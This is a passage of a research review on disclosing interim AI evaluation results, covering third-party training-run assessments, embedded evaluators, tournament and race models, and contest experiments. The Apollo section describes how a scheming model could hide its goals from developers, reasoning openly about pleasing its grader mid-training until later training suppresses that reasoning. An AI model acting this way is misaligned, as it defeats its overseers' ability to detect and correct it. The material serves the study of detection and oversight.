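Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises the wider idea of letting companies proceed whenever they can argue that a model is safe. Westover's main target is a version that blocks only dangerous deployments, which might come too late and would not prevent theft of a company's research. OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid the first problem because they apply during training. But Westover also argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable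 enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on loose judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. A dissenting report would at least put the weaknesses in writing, but reviewers would still have no agreed standard for which ones should stop a training run.

### What outside testers could do before

Outside testers had access to unfinished models well before 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that some testers of GPT-5 received versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering.

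Testers had much less freedom to share what they found. The contract excerpts in the same document treat an unreleased model's outputs, and anything a tester discovers by using it, as confidential. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. One excerpt allows disclosures required by a law or court, but testers would have had no obvious right to voluntarily warn a regulator about a checkpoint. The results therefore went mainly to OpenAI, which already controlled the training run.

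In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later the company announced that outside groups would assess models during training and evaluation as well as before launch, but it named no partners and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). A companion document asks assessors to check whether the evidence in a safety case holds up, whether the team followed its conditions, and whether training rewards deception. It also gives companies time to fix problems before publication and lets them request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay lets the developer act on a finding before rivals or attackers learn of it, but the public may never know how bad the original checkpoint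 was.

Anthropic had already chosen Accenture, a consulting firm, and agreed to pay it at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source existed yet.

### Apollo's proposal to inspect the training run

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has the most developed argument for why outsiders should examine a model before it is finished. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) is mainly about scheming, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them.

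A scheming model can escape detection only if it does nothing glaring while its developers can see what it is doing, and if they don't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. If either condition fails, testers have a chance of catching it.

The model may meet both conditions only at the end of training. Halfway through reinforcement learning, it might write openly about pleasing its grader to keep its goals. Later training could stop it from writing this without changing the goals. Engineers who tested only the final checkpoint would find nothing, while an assessor with the earlier one could read the reasoning and investigate.

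Apollo is "very uncertain" that scheming is much easier to detect during training, but it considers this likely and thinks even a plausible chance would justify starting the assessments. It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary training, so it is unclear how to test for one even with perfect access. A model could also scheme undetectably throughout the run, in which case earlier checkpoints would not help.

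The simplest kind of assessment tests checkpoints. The developer can run a fixed set of the assessor's tests and return the transcripts, or give the assessor direct access to the models. Apollo prefers direct access because the assessor can follow up on anything odd. Developers could start with the fixed tests immediately.

Data inspections go further, covering the fine-tuning examples, the reinforcement-learning tasks and rewards, and records of the model's attempts. They can show whether a model that schemed in a test also schemed during training, where it may have been rewarded for it. They can also help find the cause, which might be one faulty dataset that is fairly easy to replace, or a pressure towards scheming across hundreds of tasks that is much harder to remove. Apollo worries that company teams, which are often rushed, will tend to settle for the explanation that is easier to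 fix.

In a process review, the developer keeps a log of what it saw during the run and how it responded. Suppose engineers notice alarming reasoning and add training examples with nicer reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough rounds they may have trained the model to produce reasoning that looks good. The logs would also be the best evidence of whether interim results change training, because they would link each decision to the result that prompted it, though they couldn't show what the engineers would have done without that result. Apollo expects process reviews to be less sensitive than data inspections, but admits that nobody knows how much of this repeated correction is acceptable.

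Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that can be stated in a sentence, such as a new algorithm. A company can protect bulk information by keeping the analysis on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. It has to rely on confidentiality agreements for short secrets, because assessors can remember them. Assessors could also begin with the data from between two similar checkpoints that behave very differently, or with an old run whose secrets matter less.

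Apollo says the assessment can happen alongside training and need not delay a release. This is reasonable for the assessment itself, but acting on a serious finding would still take time. If an assessor found scheming on day 82, the company would have to choose between keeping its schedule and investigating. Apollo also suggests keeping early assessments separate from release schedules. That makes them easier to start, but a study of an old run can only inform the next one. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in companies adopting them.

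### Assessors who work inside the company

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's, usually in its offices. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already worked on site for short periods at Anthropic and OpenAI, the second time with Redwood Research. Charnock and colleagues argue that assessments should be continuous, because short visits can miss changes, and should cover how companies monitor their internal AI agents, what those agents can access, and whether models stay aligned throughout development.

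The paper considers four options for public disclosure: no information, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. It recommends detailed reports at least quarterly. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely make it look bad, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

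Escalation could likewise range from having no formal procedure to telling a senior safety employee, an independent oversight body or a government. Charnock and colleagues want one senior employee to be formally accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board. As the practice matures, particularly serious concerns would go to a government if the other routes failed.

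An embedded evaluator could therefore raise the day-82 score with the responsible executive the same afternoon, while the public might wait almost three months for the report. A government might not hear before day 90, depending on how long the company could discuss the problem before anyone declared it unresolved. In this case, a short deadline for the executive's reply would matter more than a better quarterly report.

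OpenAI's first programme, announced on 16 November, falls short of this. It includes Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

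Staff may also hesitate to speak up. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, told its oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. One of the three had been METR's technical contact during its investigation at OpenAI. The letter gives only their side of a disputed dismissal, but if they are right, this fear would affect an assessor who relies on employees to point out problems.

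### What private access can change

METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report shows that withheld material can alter an assessor's view. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk.

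METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these examples led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. This is good evidence that it matters who receives the information, even when the overall verdict stays the same. It is weaker evidence about disclosure during training, because the review came about three months after the date of Anthropic's assessment and did not report on a run still in progress.

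Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require much of what companies now do voluntarily. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block risky training. Under the plan, a company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control.

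The waiting period would give recipients far more time than the eight days left in the hypothetical training run. If a company reported every 91 days on a fixed calendar, a 60-day wait would include a reporting date about 66% of the time, and a 90-day wait would almost always include one. By then the first model would already exist, so the results could affect only how the company used it and trained its successor.

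## What models of tournaments and technology races predict

Laws and company policies determine who learns of an evaluation result and how soon, but not what those people do next. Economists have studied a similar question in contests, which is whether contestants work harder when the organiser shows them the score halfway through. Researchers have also studied whether rivals racing to build a dangerous technology take more risks when they know how close the race is. Both groups use mathematical models with simplifying assumptions, which can show how a self-interested developer might sensibly respond to a disclosure, but not how often real developers respond that way.

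Most of the predictions concern information that rivals share, so fewer of them apply to a developer that learns its own score in private.

### Announcing the score halfway through

*Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (Aoyagi, 2010) analyses a contest in which two people compete over two stages for one prize, such as a promotion. Each person's score in a stage is their effort plus some luck, and the higher total wins. Neither can see the other's effort or either score. After the first stage, the organiser sees who is ahead and by how much. The organiser decides before the contest whether to announce this to both contestants.

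In the second stage, each contestant works up to the point where a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize. Three quantities matter:

- V is the value of the prize.
- g(d) is how much a little more effort raises the chance of winning when the lead is d. It is usually largest when the scores are level, because a small push is then most likely to decide the contest.
- c′(e) is the marginal cost of effort, meaning the cost of a little more effort for someone already putting in effort e.

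If the organiser announces the lead, effort solves

c′(e) = V · g(d)

If the organiser hides it, the contestants have to average over all the leads they think possible, which the symbol E stands for:

c′(e) = V · E[g(d)]

The leader and the follower choose the same effort, because an extra point from either shifts the final gap by one point and is equally likely to change the result.

Averaging the equation for an announced lead over every possible lead gives an average marginal cost of V · E[g(d)], which is also the marginal cost when the lead is hidden. Announcing the lead therefore makes effort vary but leaves average marginal cost unchanged. The effect on average effort depends on the shape of the marginal cost curve. If the curve gets steeper as effort rises (a convex curve), variation raises the average marginal cost of any given average effort, so average effort has to fall to keep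 average marginal cost the same. If the curve flattens out (a concave curve), average effort has to rise. This follows from Jensen's inequality.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the contest is equally likely to be close (g = 1) or lopsided (g = 0.25). The average of g is then 0.625.

| Marginal cost | Effort if told it is close | Effort if told it is lopsided | Average effort if told | Effort if not told |
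|---|---|---|---|---|
| e² (convex) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| e (straight line) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| √e (concave) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

With the convex curve, a contestant whose effort would have been 0.79 without an announcement raises it by 0.21 on hearing that the contest is close and lowers it by 0.29 on hearing that it is lopsided. The announcement lowers average effort by about 5%. With the concave curve, effort rises by 0.61 if the contest is announced to be close and falls by 0.33 if it is announced to be lopsided, so average effort rises by 36%.

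Aoyagi proves that when marginal cost is convex, an organiser gets the most effort by hiding all interim results, even compared with partial announcements such as naming the leader without giving the gap. Announcing everything is best when marginal cost is concave. Each policy produces the least effort under the other cost curve, so a government that wanted developers to race less would choose the opposite of what an employer would choose to get more work out of its staff. The government would need to know whether the developers' marginal cost is convex or concave.

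Announcing the score doesn't change effort in the first stage. Extra early effort could build a lead that discourages the opponent, but it could also turn a large deficit into a small one, which would encourage the opponent to work harder. The two possibilities are equally likely when the contestants start out equal, so they cancel.

The result also depends on the organiser keeping to the announced policy. An organiser who could lie would always claim that the contest was close, and the contestants would learn to ignore the claim. *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments* (Ederer, 2010) points out that an organiser who can stay silent but can't lie ends up revealing everything. Contestants would take silence to mean a wide gap, so the organiser would announce any gap smaller than they assumed. This reasoning is weaker if the organiser might have nothing to report, which could be true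 of an AI company that chooses its own test dates.

Both Aoyagi and Ederer assume a public announcement. Aoyagi does not analyze private feedback because contestants who know different things would choose different efforts, and the equations above would no longer hold. The result about the shape of the cost curve therefore doesn't apply directly to a company whose engineers test a checkpoint and keep the score to themselves.

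### When contestants don't know how good they are

Ederer adds ability to the contest. At the start, nobody knows how able either contestant is, and a score also reveals something about the person who earned it. If ability simply adds points to the score, the earlier result survives, because a more able contestant gains no more from an extra hour of work than a less able one. Things change when ability multiplies effort. An announcement then has three effects:

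- **Evaluation:** Contestants learn how close the contest is. If the gap is wide, both tend to ease off.
- **Motivation:** Contestants learn how productive their effort is. The leader becomes more confident and works harder, while the follower loses heart.
- **Signal-jamming:** Contestants work harder before the announcement, to make the opponent believe that they are hopelessly outclassed. In equilibrium nobody is fooled, but both still put in the extra work.

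Revealing contestants' abilities can raise output by changing their motivation, even if total effort stays the same. Suppose one contestant has an ability of 1.5 and the other 0.5, output is ability times effort, and each puts in effort equal to the ability they think they have. If neither knows their ability, both assume the average of 1, put in one unit of effort and together produce 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. If the announcement reveals their abilities, they put in 1.5 and 0.5 units and produce 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Total effort is two units in both cases, but output rises because the more able contestant now supplies more of it.

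Ederer first rules out the evaluation effect by assuming a distribution of luck under which the closeness of the contest doesn't affect effort. If the marginal cost of effort also rises linearly, announcing the score always raises expected output. When luck follows a bell-shaped distribution, either announcing the score or withholding it can produce more output. In one set of calculations, an announcement raised total output when the variance in ability was 1, but lowered both effort and output when it was 0.5. More variation in ability doesn't always favour an announcement, because the gap in effort between the contestants can become too large.

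The motivation effect is the most likely of the three to apply to private feedback, because it depends on what contestants learn about themselves. A developer that sees an unexpectedly strong checkpoint might decide that its method works and put more computing power into it, even if no rival sees the score. Signal-jamming, however, requires a rival who sees the result. A developer that expected publication might push up its early scores to discourage competitors, which would make the scores a worse measure of how dangerous the model is.

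### When to announce it

The models of Aoyagi and Ederer divide the contest into two stages and can't determine how long the first should be. Wang (2017), in *Essays on Dynamic Tournaments*, treats time as continuous and has the organiser choose the date of a single report in advance. The shape of marginal cost still determines whether the report raises or lowers total effort. The date affects only the size of the change, and the date with the largest effect is always after the halfway point.

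A report near the start contains almost no news, and one near the end leaves no time to respond. Wang shows that when marginal cost is concave, the best time is some point past halfway. Moving the report later shortens the period of higher average effort that follows it, and the gap it reveals tends to be larger. But luck also has less time to affect the result after a late report, so contestants who learn that they are close have a much stronger reason to work hard. Until that point, this benefit outweighs the two drawbacks.

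The size of the effect is easy to calculate for the concave curve in the table, √e, if almost no luck remains after the contest ends. Wang's equations then give these increases in total effort compared with no report:

| Share of the contest completed at the report | Increase in total effort |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 84% (the best time) | 13.5% |
| 95% | 11.0% |

In a 90-day contest, the best date to issue a report would be about day 76. With a convex curve, the worst date is also after the halfway point. An organiser who had to issue a report but wanted to limit the loss of effort would choose the earliest or latest date allowed.

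Contestants are always worse off, on average, if they expect a report, because they would rather work steadily than hard at some times and little at others. For example, if the burden of e units of effort is e², one unit has a burden of 1, while an even chance of 0.5 or 1.5 units has an average burden of 1.25. Developers might therefore oppose a rule that published everyone's progress simply because they dislike having to change their plans, so their opposition wouldn't show that the rule increased danger.

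In all three analyses, the organiser wants more effort. An AI developer might put extra effort into making a model safer or more capable, and the equations don't distinguish between the two.

### Races in which speed costs safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each choosing how much speed to give up for safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level. If it fails, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

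A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. If a rival's AI works instead, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which is how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. The teams may know nobody's capability, including their own. Each may know only its own. Or all may know everyone's. With two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

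| Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about either team's capability can become slightly more likely to win by lowering its safety slightly, but this also makes its AI more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. When capability varies widely, the extra chance of winning isn't worth the added danger.

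A team that knows its own capability can tell whether it is likely to be behind. Weak teams cut safety to compensate, while strong teams can be careful and still compete. A risky AI therefore wins only if both teams are weak, because a strong team would beat a weak one.

When both teams have full information, the danger depends on the gap between them and on their enmity. To overtake, the follower must set its safety below the leader's by more than the gap. If the leader's safety is s, the follower could win with an AI that works with probability s − gap. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − enmity) × s. The follower prefers to stay behind as long as s is no higher than the gap divided by enmity, so the leader sets its safety at that level, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. With the same gap and an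 enmity of 0.5, the chance is 20%.

This is why publishing capabilities can raise the risk. Two strong teams with similar capabilities will both cut safety if they know how close they are, but would have been careful if each had known only its own capability. Publication can also lower the risk when enmity is low and capability doesn't vary much, as in the last row of the table. Two weak teams may then learn that they are far enough apart that cutting safety to win isn't worthwhile.

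The closest these calculations come to private feedback is the step from knowing nothing to knowing one's own capability. In that step, teams learn only how likely they are to win, since they already know exactly how dangerous each level of safety is. A real evaluation may reveal a danger that the developer had not expected, and Armstrong and colleagues leave that benefit out. Their result is therefore a poor argument against testing for danger, even though, taken literally, it suggests that developers would be safer if they didn't test their models at all. It does give reason to worry about telling developers where they stand in a race.

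### How much luck matters

In that race the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up but lets luck affect the outcome, with two states racing to develop a military technology. A parameter called decisiveness, m, sets how reliably the state with the higher performance wins. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6, and 99% if m is 50.

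In general, greater decisiveness makes the race more dangerous. Publishing capabilities is riskier than private knowledge of them only when decisiveness is high. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where enmity is 0.9 and the maximum capability is 1.44, the two are equally dangerous when decisiveness (m) is 6, and publication is safer when it is lower.

Increasing the role of luck has the most effect on rivals who know that they are level. If such a state gives up 0.01 of its safety, its chance of winning rises by about 12.5 percentage points when m is 50, but by only 1.5 points when m is 6 and luck matters more. Well-informed rivals therefore quickly stop sacrificing safety as luck becomes more important. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly, because they were never sure that a small advantage would decide the race. Publication still reduces the pressure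 on states that are far apart in capability. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing nothing remains at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with four historical cases:

| | The gap was small | The gap was large, or the follower thought so |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities were private** | South Africa's secret nuclear programme: lower risk | The US–Soviet missile race: higher risk |
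| **Capabilities were public** | The space race after Sputnik: higher risk | States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: lower risk |

The missile race shows how claims that nobody can check can push a rival to build faster. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have taken such a risky path if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. That is possible, but a true figure of four missiles might also have reassured the Americans, in which case the accuracy of the information would have mattered more than the size of the gap.

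These cases show that the theory can describe real events, but they can't test it, because they were chosen to fit it. Other explanations are possible. For instance, states that joined the treaty received nuclear technology in return and risked retaliation if they broke the rules.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's work can cause a disaster too. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, because the other's carelessness may cause a disaster anyway, and both choose less safety. This result matters for unfinished AI models because a company that never wins the race could still produce a dangerous checkpoint.

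Even an evaluation result that convinced every developer of the danger might not stop them. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though each expects to lose on average from achieving AGI. Some experimental evidence also suggests that position in a race affects caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

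### Warnings that rivals can read

In the race models above, nobody chooses whether to reveal information. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a situation closer to interim disclosure. A laboratory runs a safety evaluation partway through its work and may find proof of a dangerous capability. If it does, it can publish a warning, which lets outsiders protect themselves, for example by fixing vulnerable software. A rival also sees the warning and decides whether to speed up.

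The rival can infer from the warning that the laboratory has probably made progress, even without performance scores, because advanced projects produce dangerous results more often than others. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of dangerous results come from advanced laboratories. By speeding up, the rival gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it isn't. It loses 6 either way, including 3 for the extra accident risk that the warning has confirmed. The rival therefore speeds up if it thinks the laboratory is more than 60% likely to be advanced. If laboratories published every dangerous result, the chance would be 70% and the rival would speed up after each one.

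Voluntary warnings reveal less about how advanced a laboratory is, because an advanced laboratory has more to lose from a faster rival and so stays silent more often. With a moderate outside reward for reporting, advanced laboratories publish 18% of their dangerous results and others publish 28%. The chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory falls to exactly 60%, the point at which the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

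In the example, the chance of an accident is 3.6% before any warnings, and the table shows how different arrangements change it. Ding calculates the effects of the voluntary arrangements, and the effects of the mandatory ones follow from the same numbers.

| Arrangement | How often the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary public warnings, moderate reward | 61% | −0.02 |
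| Voluntary public warnings, large reward | 100% | +0.08 |
| Voluntary warnings, public or confidential, moderate reward | 8% | −0.16 |
| Mandatory public warnings | 100% | +0.20 |
| Mandatory confidential warnings | No public warnings | −0.40 |

The confidential channel reduces risk even though Ding assumes that it reaches fewer defenders and gives only two-thirds of the protection. When both channels are open, some advanced laboratories move to the confidential one. After a public warning, there is still a 60% chance that the laboratory is advanced, but the rival now responds much less often, so laboratories of both kinds report more.

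A larger outside reward leads laboratories to publish more warnings, but it can also make the rival respond to every one of them. Without any such reward, voluntary warnings always lower the accident risk in Ding's model, because a laboratory that gains only protection against a shared accident will publish only if that protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Warnings would no longer be guaranteed to lower the risk if the laboratory ignored harm to other people or published partly to attract customers.

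The rival's response depends on whether it can still catch up, and Ding assumes that it can. If the laboratory's lead were too large to close, news of its progress would discourage the rival, much as a wide gap makes both contestants in a tournament ease off.

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real company, and small changes to them can reverse some of the results. Mandatory public warnings raise the risk because a faster rival adds four percentage points to the chance of an accident after a dangerous result, while the defenders' work removes only three. If the defenders could remove five, publishing every warning would make everyone safer. Both mandatory figures hold only if laboratories keep running the same tests, although a duty to report could lead them to test less. The confidential figures also require that nothing leaks and that someone in government reads the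 report and acts on it.

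## Experiments and field records from contests that reveal interim scores

In a laboratory or on a contest website, researchers can show interim scores to some contestants, hide them from others, and compare what each group does next. They have tried this with students bidding money, shop staff selling computer games, and programmers competing to make the best predictions. Sports records also show what professionals do when they know their rank. These studies measure effort, quality, risk-taking and quitting. None of them involves danger to other people, the central concern in the models of technology races.

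### Bids and sums in the laboratory

In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) removed luck and skill from the contest. They had 180 students at New York University Abu Dhabi bid in pairs for a prize of 20 dirhams, a little over $5. Each player bid twice and the higher total won, but both players paid everything they bid. After the first bid, players learned one of four things about their rival's bid, depending on the round: the exact amount, whether it was higher or lower than their own, whether it was at least 5 dirhams, or whether it was at least 10.

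In theory, players who expected a profit would bid more and players who expected a loss would bid nothing, so the two players' bids should add up to 20 dirhams on average under every feedback policy. The students overbid, which gave the organiser an average profit of between 7.0% and 8.7% of the prize. The differences between the four policies could easily have been due to chance.

Feedback did affect individual players. If one player is 10 dirhams ahead after the first bid, theory predicts that the leader and the follower each have a 50% chance of bidding nothing more. The estimates imply that when students knew the exact gap, a gap of this size raised the follower's chance of stopping by about 30 percentage points and barely changed the leader's. Players were also less likely to stop if both had already bid a lot, although neither could get the money back.

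Four kinds of feedback led to similar totals in the experiment. The students played without feedback only in five practice rounds, so the experiment can't show what happens when an organiser withholds all feedback.

Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval (2009), in *Feedback and Incentives*, did compare feedback with none, and they used real work instead of bids. Their 208 students in Lyon added sets of four two-digit numbers for 20 minutes. Some earned €0.10 per correct answer. Others competed in pairs, with €17 for the higher score and nothing for the lower. All the students could see their own score, but some saw nothing of their partner's while they worked, some saw it once after ten minutes, and some saw it throughout. The competing pairs had these results:

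| Feedback on the partner's score | Average correct answers | Losers' correct answers | Losers' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 73.0 | 12.5% |
| After ten minutes | 75.9 | 64.9 | 15.2% |
| Continuous | 76.3 | 61.3 | 20.4% |

None of the differences in average score is statistically significant, but the groups were small, with 44 students in the first and 28 in the second. If the students' scores are independent, the effect of feedback after ten minutes could plausibly be anywhere from 15 fewer correct answers to seven more.

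The effect on the losers is clearer. Under continuous feedback they gave slightly fewer answers, which could be due to chance, but they got a fifth of them wrong instead of an eighth. Continuous feedback did not increase the winners' mistakes, so distraction from the screen probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that stress caused the losers' extra mistakes.

Only three of the 48 students in the competition with continuous feedback stopped early, although they could read a newspaper instead of working and 23 of the 24 who were behind halfway through went on to lose. Two of the three who stopped were winners. Most students were probably already working about as fast as they could. When Eriksson and colleagues doubled the pay per answer in an extra session without feedback, the average score rose only from 84 to 86. Feedback therefore could not have raised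 effort much, even if it made some students keener to win.

### Whether those behind give up or improve

Shop staff who were far behind in a sales contest did not respond to their position. Delfgaauw, Dur and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic Incentive Effects of Relative Performance Pay*, ran a four-week contest in a Dutch chain that sold computer games, music and films. Staff in 93 of 189 shops could each earn €75 if their shop beat three similar shops on sales relative to budget, or €150 if it won by at least ten percentage points. A weekly poster showed them the ranking. The comparison shops didn't know about the contest, so they had no reason to change what they did. A competing shop could therefore fall behind just because one of them had a good week, which let the researchers separate the effect of rank from the effect of the shop's own luck.

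Shops close to the target responded to the ranking. When their standing improved by one percentage point, their current sales performance rose by 0.73%. Shops far behind didn't respond, and the contest had no effect on average, possibly because most shops were far behind. Too few shops got far enough ahead to show whether leaders relax. Every shop that received the ranking could also win a bonus, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of the money.

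Learning of a low rank can still help someone who has no chance of winning. *More effort or better technologies?* (Clochard, Hollard and Wirtz, 2019) distinguishes two ways feedback might work. It may change how hard people try, as in the tournament models, or it may show them which methods work. Suppose a pupil starts studying with friends and her next mark rises by 8 points. If the test was easier and her classmates' marks rose by 12 points, studying with friends may have left her mark 4 points lower than it would otherwise have been. She could learn this from her rank but not from her mark alone.

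In an experiment at two schools in Iran, 174 girls aged 14 took four maths tests a week apart, marked out of 160. The top two in each class won a prize worth about a week's pay for a low-skilled worker. Girls at one school learned only their own marks, while girls at the other also privately learned their rank. Between the first and fourth tests, the average mark rose by 8.3 points at the school that gave only marks and by 18.5 at the school that also gave ranks. Even pupils who could no longer win after the third test did better on the fourth.

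That last result is hard to explain if pupils work only for the prize. Clochard and colleagues conjecture that the pupils had found better ways to study, but marks alone can't confirm it. A bigger problem is that each kind of feedback went to only one school, so a better teacher or extra revision classes at the second school could have produced the same difference.

Clochard and colleagues also think the distinction explains why earlier studies disagree. In the studies they survey, ranks mostly help people at every level when the task leaves room for better methods, as exams do. In tasks such as running or adding numbers, ranks help weak performers less and sometimes harm them. But the researchers sorted the tasks after the results were known, and they put one study of maths exams in both groups because ranks helped pupils who received them early and hurt those who received them late. The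 timing fits their argument, since pupils need time to change how they study, but it also shows how flexible the categories are.

### Live leaderboards in innovation contests

*Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studied 57 contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. The average contest had 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000. A public leaderboard showed every team's scores as they came in, but the final ranking used a separate part of the data to discourage teams from fitting their work to the leaderboard.

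The leaderboard seems to have influenced which teams kept competing. For each standard deviation by which a team trailed the leader, it was 2.8 percentage points more likely to make a given submission its last. The gap made almost no difference among the quarter of teams with the best scores. When the top score rose sharply, teams that later finished in the top ten made about 5% more submissions, and the others made about 4% fewer. Part of that difference is inevitable, because teams that keep working are more likely to finish in the top ten.

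All of these contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall couldn't compare them with contests that had none. Instead, they estimated how much effort a submission took each team and how good it was likely to be, then simulated the same contests with rivals' scores hidden. A team with a good score that can't see its rivals may stop because it thinks it has done enough, when a leaderboard might have shown it that it hadn't. In the simulations, the leaderboard increased submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7% on average. Strong teams stayed longer and weak ones left earlier. The effect varied a lot, and the leaderboard lowered the best score in about a fifth of the contests.

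These estimates depend on the simulation being right. It assumes that each team has a fixed ability and doesn't learn during the contest, so it leaves out the improvement in methods that Clochard and colleagues consider important.

Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment that needed no such assumptions. They divided 220 students at the University of Illinois into 44 contests of five. Each contest lasted ten days, and the winner received a $50 gift card. Half of the contests, chosen at random, had a leaderboard. About the same number of students took part in each group, but contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, while those without received about eight. The best scores were also higher with a leaderboard.

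Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha found the opposite in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Innovation Contests* (2019). They had 96 students at Purdue University compete in pairs over ten periods. In each period, a student could pay $1 to draw an "innovation" of random quality, and the student with the best innovation at the end won $10. All the students saw the quality of their own draws. In half of the contests, they also saw the best score so far, so they knew who was winning.

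| | Rival's position hidden | Leaderboard shown |
|---|---|---|
| Draws per contest | 8.50 | 7.54 |
| Quality of the winning innovation | 22.87 | 21.47 |
| Leaders who drew again in period 6, top score below 15 | 60% | 36% |
| Leaders who drew again in period 6, top score 15 to 25 | 16% | 8% |

The leaders caused much of the fall by saving their money once they knew they were ahead. In the sixth period, 59% of followers still paid for another draw when the top score was low. Hudja and colleagues' theory had predicted the lower effort and lower quality, but the students drew more often with a leaderboard than it implied.

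In the Illinois contests without a leaderboard, students got no feedback, so adding one also let them see how good their own work was. At Purdue, everyone could already see this, so the leaderboard added only information about the rival. Much of the Illinois increase from eight submissions to 39 may therefore have come from students learning their own scores. The Kaggle simulations support this reading, because the simulated teams always saw their own scores and the leaderboard had a much smaller effect.

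The Purdue experiment and Kaggle contests also differ in other ways that may matter. A leader at Purdue had one rival, while a leader on Kaggle has hundreds, including some who have not yet entered. A student who pays for a random draw learns nothing that would improve the next draw, whereas a programmer who sees a bad score can change the program.

### Who stays and how good the work is

*Performance feedback in competitive product development* (Gross, 2017) examined 4,294 commercial logo design contests in which designers could receive ratings before the deadline. Feedback reduced participation but improved the quality of later entries.

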